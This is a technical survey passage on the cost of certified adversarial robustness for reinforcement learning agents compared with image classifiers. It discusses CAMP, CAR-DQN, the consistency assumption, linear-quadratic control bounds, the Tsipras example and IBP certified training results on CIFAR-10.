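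Here a₁ and a₂ are the actions with the highest and second-highest Q-values, and η is the difference between the largest and smallest Q-values in the current batch.

Adding this term directly to ordinary Q-learning led to overestimated Q-values. SA-DQN's fixed margin seems to cause the same problem. CAMP avoids it by training two networks. A reference network learns from rewards in the usual way, with noisy observations. The main network learns to choose the same actions as the reference network while widening the gap between its own Q-values. The penalty is meant to apply only when the reference network also ranks a₁ as the better action.

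The largest improvement was in CartPole, a simple task in which a cart balances a pole. With five frames of observation and σ = 0.4, CAMP achieved twice the certified return of ordinary training on noisy observations for total attack budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The gains in Pong, Freeway and BankHeist were smaller. In these games, the main network also trained for an extra million steps after the reference network had finished its 10 million, which could account for some of the difference.

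CAMP's loss by itself appears to reduce clean return only slightly. When trained without noise, CAMP agents matched standard agents in one-point Pong, a short version of Freeway and one version of CartPole, and scored 2 percent lower in the other (195.8 against 199.5). This comparison measures the effect of the extra loss, but not of the noise that a certificate requires. Varying the robustness weight λ between 0.5 and 16 made little difference to certified returns in most CartPole tests. Certified returns fell in a few cases, mainly when a small weight was combined with a lot of noise or a large weight with little noise.

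CAMP raises certified return but doesn't remove the trade-off. According to the paper, an agent's certified return is well below what the same agent can earn without noise, and it quickly drops to zero as the certified radius grows.

An agent with a lower clean return can have a higher certified return, because the certificate depends heavily on how often the noisy agent does badly. Suppose one agent always scores 80, while another scores 100 in 90 percent of episodes and zero in the rest, for an average of 90. Under an attack with a total budget of σ, the formula from Kumar and colleagues guarantees the second agent an average of only 61, while the first is still certain to score 80.

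This helps explain why moderate risk aversion raised certified bounds in the experiments by Li and colleagues at the University of Houston. Their training objective is approximately the average return minus a multiple of the return's variance, so it favours steadier agents even if they earn less on average. The benefit was greatest at large perturbation budgets.

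## Must a robust policy give up return in principle?

A robust policy must have a lower return than an ordinary one in some tasks, but not in all. The loss is unavoidable when a perturbation can hide a difference that affects which action is best, and the wrong action greatly reduces return. If the best action is the same for every perturbed version of an observation, or the alternatives are almost equally good, a policy can be robust with little or no loss of return.

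To find what a robust policy must give up in principle, we compare it with the best possible policy rather than with a trained agent. The loss can't be negative, because no policy has a higher clean return than the best one. So if a certified agent truly has a higher clean return than a standard agent, the standard agent wasn't optimal.

### A task with an unavoidable loss

Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions. Action 1 keeps the agent where it is, and action 2 moves it from state 1 to 2, 2 to 3, or 3 back to 1. The agent earns a point for leaving state 1 and a point for every step it stays in state 2 or 3. The discount factor is 0.99, so a point at every step adds up to 100. The adversary can show the agent any of the three states at any time. (The values here follow the paper's discussion, which doesn't match the transitions printed in its appendix.)

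| Policy | Clean, from state 1 | Clean, from state 2 | Clean, from state 3 | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 from every state |
| Move or stay with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 | unchanged |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 | unchanged |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 | unchanged |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 | unchanged |

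The policy in the top row is the best one without an attack, but the adversary can make every one of its actions wrong. When the agent is in state 1, the adversary shows it state 2, so the agent stays and earns nothing. In the other two states, the adversary shows it state 1, so the agent moves on and again earns nothing. The policy that moves or stays at random does not depend on the observed state, so no attack can affect it, but its return is half the top-row policy's clean return.

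The task doesn't require losing half the return. The last row of the table isn't in the paper but follows from the same rules, and its policy earns more than the even coin toss from every state. Under attack, a memoryless policy can earn at most about 61 from state 1, because the adversary can always show it the same state. This reduces the policy to a coin toss with fixed odds, and the best one stays about 90 percent of the time. The unavoidable loss from state 1 is therefore about 39 percent.

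An agent that always stays earns the full 100 from states 2 and 3, so it loses no return there. But it earns nothing from state 1. No single policy does best under attack from every starting state, and Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that an optimal robust policy doesn't always exist.

The example is extreme in two ways. The adversary can replace any observation with any other, so the agent's observations carry no information, whereas a perturbation within a budget of 1/255 barely changes a game screen. The policies also have no memory. An agent with memory that knew it was starting in state 1 could move once and then stay forever, which earns 100 whatever the adversary shows it.

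### A limit on the gap, not on the cost

Zhang and colleagues' bound limits how much value an attack can remove when perturbations barely change the policy's action probabilities, but the clean and attacked values can still both be low. In the three-state task, no perturbation changes these probabilities for the even coin toss or for the policy that always stays, so neither loses anything to an attack. Yet from state 1 the coin toss earns 50, while always staying earns nothing. Training with a robustness term based on this bound can therefore close the gap between clean and attacked return by lowering the clean return.

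### When the best ordinary policy is also robust

Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the three-state task is unusual. Their consistency assumption is that no allowed perturbation changes which action is best. If it holds, the ordinary optimal policy is also the optimal robust policy.

The optimal policy takes the same actions with or without an attack, so its return under attack equals its clean return, which is the highest possible. No other policy can do better under attack, because an adversary can always leave the observations unchanged.

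In the 2025 version, Li and colleagues move the assumption into the definition of the adversary, who may use only perturbations that leave the best action unchanged. The theorem then holds by construction, but it is still an open question whether real attackers are limited in this way.

Taken literally, the assumption is very strong, because it can imply that the same action is best in every state. Suppose the state is a joint angle that can take any value in a range. If each angle has the same best action as every angle within ε of it, then those angles share that action with their own neighbours, and so on across the whole range.

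This problem may not arise with Atari screens. Two frames that require different actions usually show some object in a different place, which changes a few pixels by much more than 1/255, so no sequence of real frames, each only slightly different from the last, connects them. The assumption is therefore plausible for Atari at the usual budget but much less plausible for robots, where the best motor command shifts a little with almost every change in the readings. The theorems also assume a finite number of actions, although the 2025 paper applies the approach to robots with continuous actions.

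### Average errors and worst-case errors

Even if the best policy is already robust, DQN agents that aim for it are very fragile. Li and colleagues attribute this to the way training measures error. They construct a task in which a network with a tiny average error still has a harmful perturbation near almost every state.

Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the network picks the right action except in 100 intervals, each 0.0001 wide and spaced 0.01 apart. These intervals cover only 1 percent of the states, so they barely reduce the clean return. But an adversary with a budget of 0.01 can reach one from any state.

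A network whose largest error is small can't have such spikes. If every Q-value is within δ of its true value, the network can rank two actions wrongly only where their true values differ by at most 2δ. The vulnerable states are then those where actions are nearly tied. In Li and colleagues' example, the share of vulnerable states falls to about 2ε.

Training can't measure the distance to the true Q-values, because nobody knows them. It measures the Bellman error, which is how far a Q-value is from the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For largest errors, the two are related by

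largest Q-value error ≤ largest Bellman error / (1 − γ)

Li and colleagues prove that some Q-values can have large errors even when the average Bellman error is tiny. Bounding the largest Bellman error does limit the error in every Q-value, but the limit is loose at γ = 0.99, where a Bellman error of 0.01 allows a Q-value error of 1. By comparison, one step of delay in Freeway changes the return by only 0.01 to 0.02.

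To test the argument, Li and colleagues trained agents on different measures of the Bellman error. In the next table, the "average" and "squared" agents had no perturbations in training. The last column shows CAR-DQN with equal weight on every sample. Each entry gives clean return, then return under PGD at 1/255.

| Game | Average error | Squared error | CAR-DQN | CAR-DQN, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
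| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 20.6 / 20.7 |
| Freeway | 33.9 / 0.0 | 21.8 / 21.7 | 33.3 / 33.2 | 31.5 / 30.9 |
| BankHeist | 1,325.5 / 27.0 | 1,314.5 / 18.5 | 1,356.0 / 1,356.5 | 1,326.0 / 1,316.0 |
| RoadRunner | 43,795 / 0 | 30,620 / 0 | 49,500 / 48,230 | 40,890 / 36,760 |

Under attack, CAR-DQN loses almost none of its return, while the agents trained on average or squared error lose nearly all of theirs. The exception is the squared-error agent in Freeway, which probably just moves up all the time.

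This comparison changes two things at once, since CAR-DQN both trains on perturbed images and gives more weight to samples with large errors. The last column, where all samples have equal weight, helps separate the two effects. That agent keeps between 76 and 99 percent of CAR-DQN's attacked return, so most of the robustness comes from training on the worst perturbation of each image. Giving more weight to the worst samples adds less. The version closest to the theory, which trains on only the worst sample in each batch, scored about half as much as CAR-DQN in RoadRunner.

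Li and colleagues also point out that CAR-DQN's clean and attacked returns overlap throughout training, which they consider confirmation that the optimal policy is robust. The overlap shows that the attack has little effect on the agent, but the agent need not be optimal, because choosing actions by coin toss in the three-state task would produce the same overlap.

### How many states break the assumption?

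Li and colleagues accept that the consistency assumption fails in some states, but consider them negligible. They estimate that these states make up roughly ε^d of the state space, where d is the number of dimensions. This fraction is practically zero for any realistic d.

Their proof gives this figure only when actions tie for best at a finite number of isolated points. Usually the states where one action takes over from another form a surface. Every state within ε of that surface violates the assumption, so the share of such states is proportional to ε in any dimension. Li and colleagues' own example has one dimension, so its 2ε fits both formulas.

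The difference is very large in higher dimensions. Suppose a state consists of ten readings between 0 and 1, and the best action changes when the first reading passes 0.5. With a budget of 0.05, the assumption fails whenever that reading is between 0.45 and 0.55, which is 10 percent of all states, whereas the formula ε^d gives about one in ten trillion.

A boundary that depends on all the readings is even worse. If the best action changes when the sum of the ten readings passes 5, an adversary can shift the sum by 0.5, which is enough to move it across the boundary in about 40 percent of states.

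These shares treat all states as equally likely, but an agent visits only some of them. It may avoid the boundary or spend most of its time there. For example, an agent that balances a pole by pushing left or right keeps the pole nearly upright, which is where the better push switches direction.

Certification rates give some idea of how often Atari agents come near a boundary, because a certified frame is out of reach of the network's own boundary. The CAR-DQN agents in the table were certified on 98.5 percent of frames in Pong, 98.1 percent in Freeway, 96.9 percent in BankHeist and 94.7 percent in RoadRunner. At most 1.5 to 5.3 percent of frames were therefore close to a boundary, depending on the game. The RoadRunner agent in the main CAR-DQN results was certified on only 76 percent of frames, so the limit there is a much less reassuring 24 percent.

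These figures describe the decision boundary the network learned, which robust training pushes away from the training frames. The optimal policy's boundary could be elsewhere. But the figures show that an agent can score well in these games while encountering few frames where a perturbation of 1/255 could change its action.

### Why mistakes near a boundary may be cheap

Even an agent that is often near a boundary may lose little return. If action values change smoothly there, the two best actions are equally good at the boundary, and choosing the wrong one nearby is only slightly worse.

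To make this precise, suppose the optimal Q-function is L-Lipschitz in the state, meaning that moving the state by a distance x changes the Q-value of any action by at most Lx. The agent is in state s but sees ŝ, at most ε away. It takes â, the best action for ŝ, when it should have taken a*, the best action for s. Then

Q(s, â) ≥ Q(ŝ, â) − Lε ≥ Q(ŝ, a*) − Lε ≥ Q(s, a*) − 2Lε

The outer steps use the Lipschitz condition, once for each action, and the middle one holds because â is the best action for ŝ. A perturbed observation therefore costs at most 2Lε at each step. Adding up the discounted losses over all steps gives a total of at most

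2Lε/(1 − γ)

This bound on what the ordinary optimal policy loses under attack also limits how much clean return a robust policy must give up. The policy with the highest attacked return from a given starting state has a clean return at least as high as its attacked return, which is at least as high as the ordinary optimal policy's attacked return. Its clean return is therefore also within 2Lε/(1 − γ) of the best possible.

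With rewards of up to 1 per step, γ = 0.99, L = 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is 10 points out of a possible 100. With L = 10, it is the full 100 points, so it rules nothing out. Both figures assume that the adversary causes the largest possible mistake at every step. If it can change the action at only 2 percent of steps, weighted by the discount, the limits fall to 0.2 and 2 points.

A theorem by Li and colleagues about smooth environments has an error term of nearly the same form, 2γεL/(1 − γ). Their L combines the smoothness of the rewards with the smoothness of the transitions, and it multiplies the transition part by at least 99 when γ = 0.99 and rewards go up to 1. The error term is therefore small only if the environment responds very smoothly.

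High return under attack is a weaker requirement than a certificate for every action. In a continuous state space, any policy that uses two different actions has a boundary between them, and no method can certify the action right next to that boundary. The certificate fails there even if both actions are equally good.

### Cliffs, contacts and narrow bridges

The argument fails where a tiny difference in the state has a large effect. A step forward is safe a little way back from a cliff and fatal at the edge, so the value of that action changes abruptly. Similarly, a robot's foot can push the robot forward when it is touching the ground but not when it is just above it. No finite L describes a jump in value, and a very steep change makes L so large that the limit is useless.

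Suppose an agent loses a point per step and can reach its goal in 10 steps by crossing a bridge 8 centimetres wide, or in 30 steps by walking around. If its position readings are wrong by at most 3 centimetres, it can aim for the middle and cross safely, so the robust policy gives up no return. If they can be wrong by 5 centimetres, an adversary can steer it over the side. The robust policy then has to walk around, which lowers its return by 20 points even when every reading is correct, and a better network or a tighter proof wouldn't recover those points.

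In this example, the robust policy gives up no return until the possible error exceeds half the width of the bridge, and then it gives up 20 points. Results at a small budget may therefore be a poor guide to how much return is lost at a larger one.

The standard SAC agent's fast gait in HalfCheetah may be similar to this bridge. The gait depended so heavily on accurate readings that random noise within the budget cut the agent's return by about 40 percent.

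### Linear control, where theorists can compute the price

Control engineers have studied the same conflict for decades in linear-quadratic control, a setting simple enough to solve exactly. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus random noise, and the goal is to keep a quadratic cost low, so lower numbers are better in this section.

In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022) add an adversary that disturbs the state rather than the observation. Its objective penalizes each unit of squared disturbance, so a lower penalty per unit makes the adversary stronger.

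The simplest version of their model has one state x and one action u. The next state is x + u plus noise with a variance of 1, and each step costs x² + u². The best ordinary controller sets u = −0.618x and has an average cost of 1.618. Against an adversary with a penalty of 4, the best controller reacts more strongly, with u = −0.758x. Working through the formulas gives these costs:

| Controller | Clean cost | Cost under attack |
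|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.618 | 6.49 |
| Robust | 1.673 | 6.16 |

The attack here has an average squared size of about 0.76, so it is nearly as strong as the noise. The robust controller's cost is 3.4 percent higher than the ordinary controller's without an attack and 5 percent lower under attack. Raising the penalty to 16 makes the adversary much weaker, and without an attack the best robust controller's cost is then only 0.16 percent higher than the ordinary controller's.

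The price falls this quickly because it depends on the square of the change to the controller. In this example, the formula from Lee and colleagues reduces to

extra clean cost = 2.618 × (variance of x) × (change in the controller's coefficient)²

The coefficient changes by 0.14 and the variance is 1.06, which gives the extra cost of 0.055. Near the optimum, a small change to a controller barely raises its cost, so a little robustness adds almost nothing and each further increase adds more.

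How much return a robust policy gives up depends on the system. Lee and colleagues prove an upper limit on this loss that rises when the controls have little influence over some part of the state, and a lower limit that rises when disturbances can easily move the system despite the ordinary controller. In a simulation of a Boeing 747's flight controls with ordinary random noise, their robust controller performed nearly as well as the ordinary one.

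*Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proves a strict trade-off for linear filters, which estimate the state of a system from noisy measurements. The less a filter's error depends on the amount of sensor noise, the less accurate the filter must be when the noise is as expected.

Filtering a single noisy measurement shows the pattern. Suppose the true value has a variance of 1, the sensor noise has a variance of r, and the filter multiplies the measurement by K. The average squared error is (1 − K)² + K²r, so the error's sensitivity to r is K². With r = 1, K = 0.5 minimizes the error at 0.50, with a sensitivity of 0.25. Lowering K to 0.4 raises the error by only 4 percent and cuts the sensitivity by 36 percent. The most robust filter has K = 0, so its output does not depend on the measurement, like a policy that takes the same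 action whatever the observation.

The trade-off is strict here because the estimate responds to every change in the measurement, so any reduction in sensitivity changes the estimate. When a policy chooses among a few discrete actions, a Q-value can often change without changing which action it chooses. Al Makdah and colleagues also measure the average effect of a change in the noise rather than that of the worst perturbation, so their theorem doesn't directly cover the adversary in this report.

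In *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023) cover a worst-case adversary that can corrupt measurements. For a system with one state and one sensor, they find that robustness reduces accuracy more when the sensor picks up the state only weakly. In a task with two states, poor sensing and poor control made each other's effects worse.

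Their last example is a cart that balances a pole while a camera tracks one point on the pole. The lower the point, the less its position reveals about the pole's angle. In a linear approximation of the task, a lower point made the trade-off more severe.

When Lee and colleagues simulated the nonlinear pole with a little random noise and no adversary, the robust controller did much better than the ordinary one at each of the three points on the pole where they aimed the camera. The ordinary controller is optimal only for the linear approximation, and robustness made up for some of the approximation's errors. Certified agents may sometimes outscore standard ones for a similar reason, since imperfect training leaves standard agents room for improvement.

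### Three sources of cost

A measured clean-return cost can come from the task, from the looseness of the certificate, or from the network and its training. Five returns are needed to separate them:

| Symbol | Clean return of | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| B | the best possible policy | 1,000 |
| T | the best policy that really is robust enough | 980 |
| C | the best policy that the bounds can prove robust enough | 950 |
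| A | the certified agent | 900 |
| S | the standard agent | 880 |

The measured cost is S − A, which can be written as

(B − T) + (T − C) + (C − A) − (B − S)

In this example, the task lowers return by 20 points, and the looseness of the certificate lowers it by another 30. Imperfect training lowers the certified agent's return by a further 50 points, but it lowers the standard agent's by 120. The measured loss is therefore 20 + 30 + 50 − 120 = −20, so the certified agent scores 20 points higher. The measured loss can be negative even when the task and the certificate both reduce return.

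Experiments measure only A and S, but a single good agent can show that a loss of return is unnecessary. In Pong, SA-DQN had the maximum score of 21 and certificates for all its actions at 1/255, so neither the task nor the certificate requires any loss at that level, at least for the starting conditions tested.

The same reasoning applies to SA-DQN's collapse in BankHeist when it was trained with IBP alone. RADIAL-DQN succeeded with the same kind of bounds, which shows that IBP can certify nearly all the actions of a good BankHeist policy, so SA-DQN lost return mainly because of how it was trained.

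The certificate probably matters more at larger perturbation budgets. Wu and Vorobeychik's agents kept most of their return under attacks of 10/255, where interval bounds are too loose to be very informative. If we required a certificate at that budget, C could be far below T.

Nakanishi and colleagues' HalfCheetah agents lost nearly half their return without provable bounds, so the certificate isn't needed to explain the loss there. The remaining possible causes are the task and the training. A robust agent that ran as fast as the standard one would show that training caused the loss, but repeated failures to produce one can't prove that the task makes it impossible.

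## Is the trade-off the same as in image classifiers?

The trade-off is only partly the same. Certified image classifiers lose accuracy on every common benchmark harder than handwritten digits, and at larger perturbation budgets they lose more than a third of it. In Li and colleagues' tests at a budget of 1/255, certified Atari agents scored between 12 percent lower and 19 percent higher than a standard agent. Easier tasks, smaller budgets and weaker baselines explain some of this difference. Sequential decisions may explain the rest, because an agent often loses little by taking its second-best action and can avoid situations where a small perturbation would change its choice.

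### One strong feature and many weak ones

A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under the worst allowed perturbation. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a task in which a classifier with near-perfect clean accuracy can't also be robust.

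Each example has a label of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95 percent of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51 percent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9 percent of the time.

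An adversary that can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the average of the weak features from about 0.03 to about −0.03 when the label is +1. This is the average they would have if the label were −1. The strong feature stays close to +1 or −1.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ × p/(1 − p)

where p is how often the strong feature is right. With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 99 percent clean accuracy is at most 19 percent robust.

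This happens because the classifier can follow only one set of features when they conflict. Without an adversary, the strong feature is wrong in 5 percent of cases. A classifier that errs in only 1 percent of all cases must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of these conflicts. The adversary creates the same conflict in the 95 percent of cases where the strong feature is right. The inputs look the same, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, but now they are wrong. It is therefore right in at most one-fifth of the 95 percent, or 19 percent of all cases.

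A classifier with 96 percent clean accuracy can have at most 76 percent robust accuracy, while one that uses only the strong feature has 95 percent clean and robust accuracy. More data wouldn't help, because the limit applies even when the data distribution is known exactly.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) disputes that these perturbations are proper adversarial examples. One reason to object is that the attack changes which label is the best choice. In the example above, the weak features after the attack typically favour the wrong label by odds of about 66 million to 1, while the strong feature favours the right one by 19 to 1, so an observer who knew the distribution would also choose the wrong label. Li and colleagues' consistency assumption rules out such changes for agents.

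### Are real images like this?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images of different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust in principle. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel value. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the smallest distance between training images of different classes is 0.212. The usual limit on a perturbation is 0.031, or 8/255.

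If classes are at least 2r apart, choosing the class that contains the nearest possible image gives perfect accuracy and robustness to perturbations smaller than r, because such a perturbation leaves an image closer to its own class than to any other. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, or about 27/255. This value comes from only the images in the dataset, so the argument holds only if other images of these classes are at least as far apart.

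Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" and attribute it to the training methods. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the loss of accuracy appeared on unseen images. A network trained on attacks correctly labelled 99.84 percent of its training images, compared with 100 percent for a standard network, but only 83.51 percent of unseen images, compared with 93.81 percent. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the loss of accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, it raised one robust method's accuracy on unperturbed images from 92.39 to 95.19 percent, compared with 96.66 percent for a standard network with dropout.

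A robust classifier can exist even when training can't find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves this for a family of two-class tasks. Every task in the family has a classifier with 100 percent robust accuracy, and ordinary learning finds one with 100 percent clean accuracy. But any learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51 percent, hardly better than guessing, because the data don't contain enough information to identify the robust rule.

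### Current results on CIFAR-10

A classifier's certified accuracy is the share of test images that it provably labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. The benchmark *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compares the main training methods using one seven-layer network. These methods include plain IBP and MTL-IBP, which mixes the loss on IBP bounds with the loss on attacked images.

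Three papers report better results. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, in which the certified network also learns to imitate the internal features of a network trained on attacks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, in which the certified network imitates such a network's output probabilities instead. It also lists SortNet, whose architecture prevents its output from changing faster than its input. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports a more thorough search for good settings of existing methods, including SABR, which computes interval bounds on only a small part of the ball.

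| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.3% | not reported | 91.3% | not reported |
| Attacks (PGD) | 88.7% | about 0% | 78.7% | about 0% |
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% | 64.4% | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| SABR, retuned | 82.0% | 64.1% | 56.1% | 34.3% |
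| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

Even the certified network with the highest clean accuracy loses 9 points at 2/255 and 35 points at 8/255. Progress at the larger budget has almost stopped. Kaulen and colleagues found that well-tuned IBP, the oldest of these methods, reaches 51.0 percent clean and 35.4 percent certified accuracy at 8/255.

Some of the loss of clean accuracy in older papers was due to poor tuning. At 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues raised the clean accuracy of CROWN-IBP, which combines IBP with a tighter relaxation, from 67.6 to 76.3 percent and its certified accuracy from 57.1 to 60.9 percent. These figures are somewhat inflated because they chose settings on the test images, as is common. When they tuned on separate images at 2/255, every method did worse.

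In image classifiers, more of the lost clean accuracy comes from making robustness provable than from the robustness itself. At 2/255, De Palma's network trained on attacks had a clean accuracy of 88.2 percent, about 3 points below the standard network in *CTBENCH*. The certified network that learned from it lost another 7 points. At 8/255, the corresponding losses were 13 and 23 points, so provability accounted for about two-thirds of the total loss at each budget. In reinforcement learning agents, however, training on bounds didn't consistently lower clean return more than using attacks in the training loss did.

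### Why bounds restrict a network too much

Training on interval bounds discourages networks from letting one signal cancel another. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows this for networks of linear layers. For two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and a budget of ε for every input, the true half-widths of the output intervals are ε times the row sums of |W₂W₁|. Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes absolute values at each layer, so it gives ε times the row sums of |W₂||W₁|.

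Suppose two hidden units each copy the same input, and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, but if the input can vary by ±ε, interval bound propagation (IBP) gives the output an interval of ±2ε. In another example, with ReLU units, the wrong class's score is always at least 0.3 below the right one's, but the IBP bound allows it to be up to 0.6 above.

IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. In a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and no zero weights, this condition leaves only 19 of the 100 signs in the combined matrix free. The 2023 paper finds that IBP training pushes networks close to this condition, which lowers clean accuracy, even though robustness doesn't generally require the condition.

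Newer methods apply the bounds less strictly during training and use a slower, more exact verifier afterwards. In *CTBENCH*, the networks that IBP had restricted least had the highest certified accuracy at small budgets, but relaxing the restriction didn't reliably help at large ones.

Many certified agents, including RADIAL-DQN, still use the older approach of applying IBP to the whole ball. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, plain IBP reduced clean accuracy by 24 points. In Li and colleagues' tests, however, RADIAL-DQN at 1/255 lost only 2 percent of its clean return in Freeway and none in the other three games. If classifiers and agents face the same trade-off, something about these games must make it much milder.

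### Wrong labels and second-best actions

A classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog gets no credit, however close the two scores were, but an agent that chooses the worse of two nearly equal actions loses almost no return. If action values change smoothly with the state, the mistakes caused by small perturbations are always between actions of nearly equal value.

RS-DQN gives some idea of how much this matters. Zhang and colleagues describe it as treating the Q-network's preferred actions as labels and applying a certified defence designed for classifiers. RS-DQN lost much of its clean return in BankHeist and RoadRunner. RADIAL-DQN, which puts little weight on near-ties, lost none in either game in two of the three sets of measurements. However, RADIAL-DQN also trained for much longer, so the comparison is only suggestive.

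An agent's mistakes can also hurt its performance far more than a classifier's do. A classifier that makes one additional mistake per 100 images loses one percentage point of accuracy. An agent that makes a fatal mistake at one step in 100 survives for only about 100 steps on average, even if the episode could last 1,000. Sequential decisions therefore soften the trade-off only in tasks where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

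### Fixed data and self-generated data

A classifier's training images don't depend on its predictions, whereas an agent's actions affect what it observes next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, draws the same distinction between supervised and reinforcement learning.

Applying classifier defences directly to agents is risky. Training on attacked images reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 2.6 points at a perturbation size of 2/255, but attacking PPO agents during training removed nearly all their clean return on Hopper. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work by Behzadan and Munir, in which training a DQN on attacks raised its score under attack in Pong only from −21 to −5.

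Certified training doesn't attack the agent while it plays, but it can still narrow the agent's experience until the policy barely reacts to its observations. A classifier doesn't face this feedback loop, because its training set still contains every class even if the classifier predicts "cat" for every image.

The feedback can also help an agent. A robot that falls less often spends more of its training walking, so it collects better data. Because an agent generates its own training data, robustness can lower its clean return by more or less than it lowers a classifier's clean accuracy.

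### Training images and unseen images

Researchers test classifiers on images that were not in the training set, but usually test Atari agents on the game they trained on. *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* notes that agents typically train in a single, unchanging environment. Yang and colleagues' results show that this could matter a lot, since training on attacks lowered accuracy by 10 points on new images but by only 0.16 points on training images.

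This comparison matters less for certified training, which seems to reduce accuracy on the training images too. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues increased an extra regularization term until accuracy on training and unseen images roughly matched. MTL-IBP, which mislabels 46 percent of unseen images at 8/255, must therefore mislabel a large share of its training images too, although the extra term may account for some of these errors. ProcGen agents trained on bounds also lost return on their training levels. Atari agents are tested on the game they trained on, but that can't by itself explain why they lose so little return.

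Robustly trained classifiers and agents also share a weakness to changes in brightness. Mao and colleagues tested certified training on digit images altered in 15 ways and found that it often helped but failed when the brightness changed. Korkmaz found that robustly trained agents perform worse than standard ones under changes such as altered brightness.

### Distance from the ceiling

A standard classifier usually has less room for improvement than a standard agent. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the standard network in *CTBENCH* has a clean accuracy of 99.5 percent, so robust training could add at most half a percentage point. Many standard agents in published comparisons fall far short of the best possible return.

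Robust training can also help a classifier that has room to improve. Tsipras and colleagues found that when they had only a few training images, training on adversarial examples raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added data and eventually became a loss.

A similar effect appears in networks that predict numbers instead of labels. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) adds a penalty on the width of IBP intervals. With a robustness weight of 0.0001, the error on unseen data was close to that of an ordinary network and sometimes lower. Larger weights made the predictions less accurate.

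A gain in clean return therefore doesn't prove that agents face a different trade-off from image classifiers. If the gain comes from comparison with a weak standard agent, it should shrink as that agent improves, as it did for SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO on Hopper. The Humanoid result fits this explanation less well, because the certified agent kept a clear lead after Zhang and colleagues tuned the standard one.

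### Budgets and difficulty

Most Atari experiments use a budget of 1/255, compared with 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. This difference matters, but classifiers can lose a lot of accuracy even at 1/255. On TinyImageNet, a 200-class photograph dataset that is harder than CIFAR-10, the standard network in *CTBENCH* has a clean accuracy of 48.0 percent. Training with IBP at 1/255 reduces it to 26.8 percent, a relative loss of 44 percent. Newer methods lose much less, and De Palma's certified network reaches 43.9 percent.

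On an easy task, the loss can almost disappear even at a much larger budget. On MNIST, AD-CERT has a clean accuracy of 99.25 percent at a budget of 0.1 (about 26/255), only 0.25 points below the standard network. The difficulty of the task matters at least as much as the budget. Atari screens, with their flat colours and few moving objects, may be more like MNIST's digits than photographs.

The distance between classes doesn't fully explain why certified training reduces clean performance more on some tasks than on others. CIFAR-10 classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist at a perturbation radius of 8/255, yet certified networks lose at least 35 points of clean accuracy at that radius. Atari frames that need different actions may also be far apart, but that alone wouldn't guarantee a small loss of unperturbed return.

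At larger perturbation budgets, the fairest comparison is between agents and classifiers that both lack certificates. Wu and Vorobeychik's agents trained on bounds lost 2 to 8 percent of their clean return in three games and resisted attacks of 10/255. Classifiers trained on attacks lost 14 percent of their clean accuracy at 8/255. The agents did better, but they had repeated attempts at each stage of training, and their images were much easier to interpret.

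### Correct answers and unchanged answers

An action certification rate of 99 percent and a certified accuracy of 65 percent measure different things, because certified accuracy counts only correct labels, while the action certification rate counts every action that provably can't change, including bad ones. A CIFAR-10 classifier that labels every image "cat" has a certified accuracy of 10 percent, while an agent that always takes the same action has a certification rate of 100 percent.

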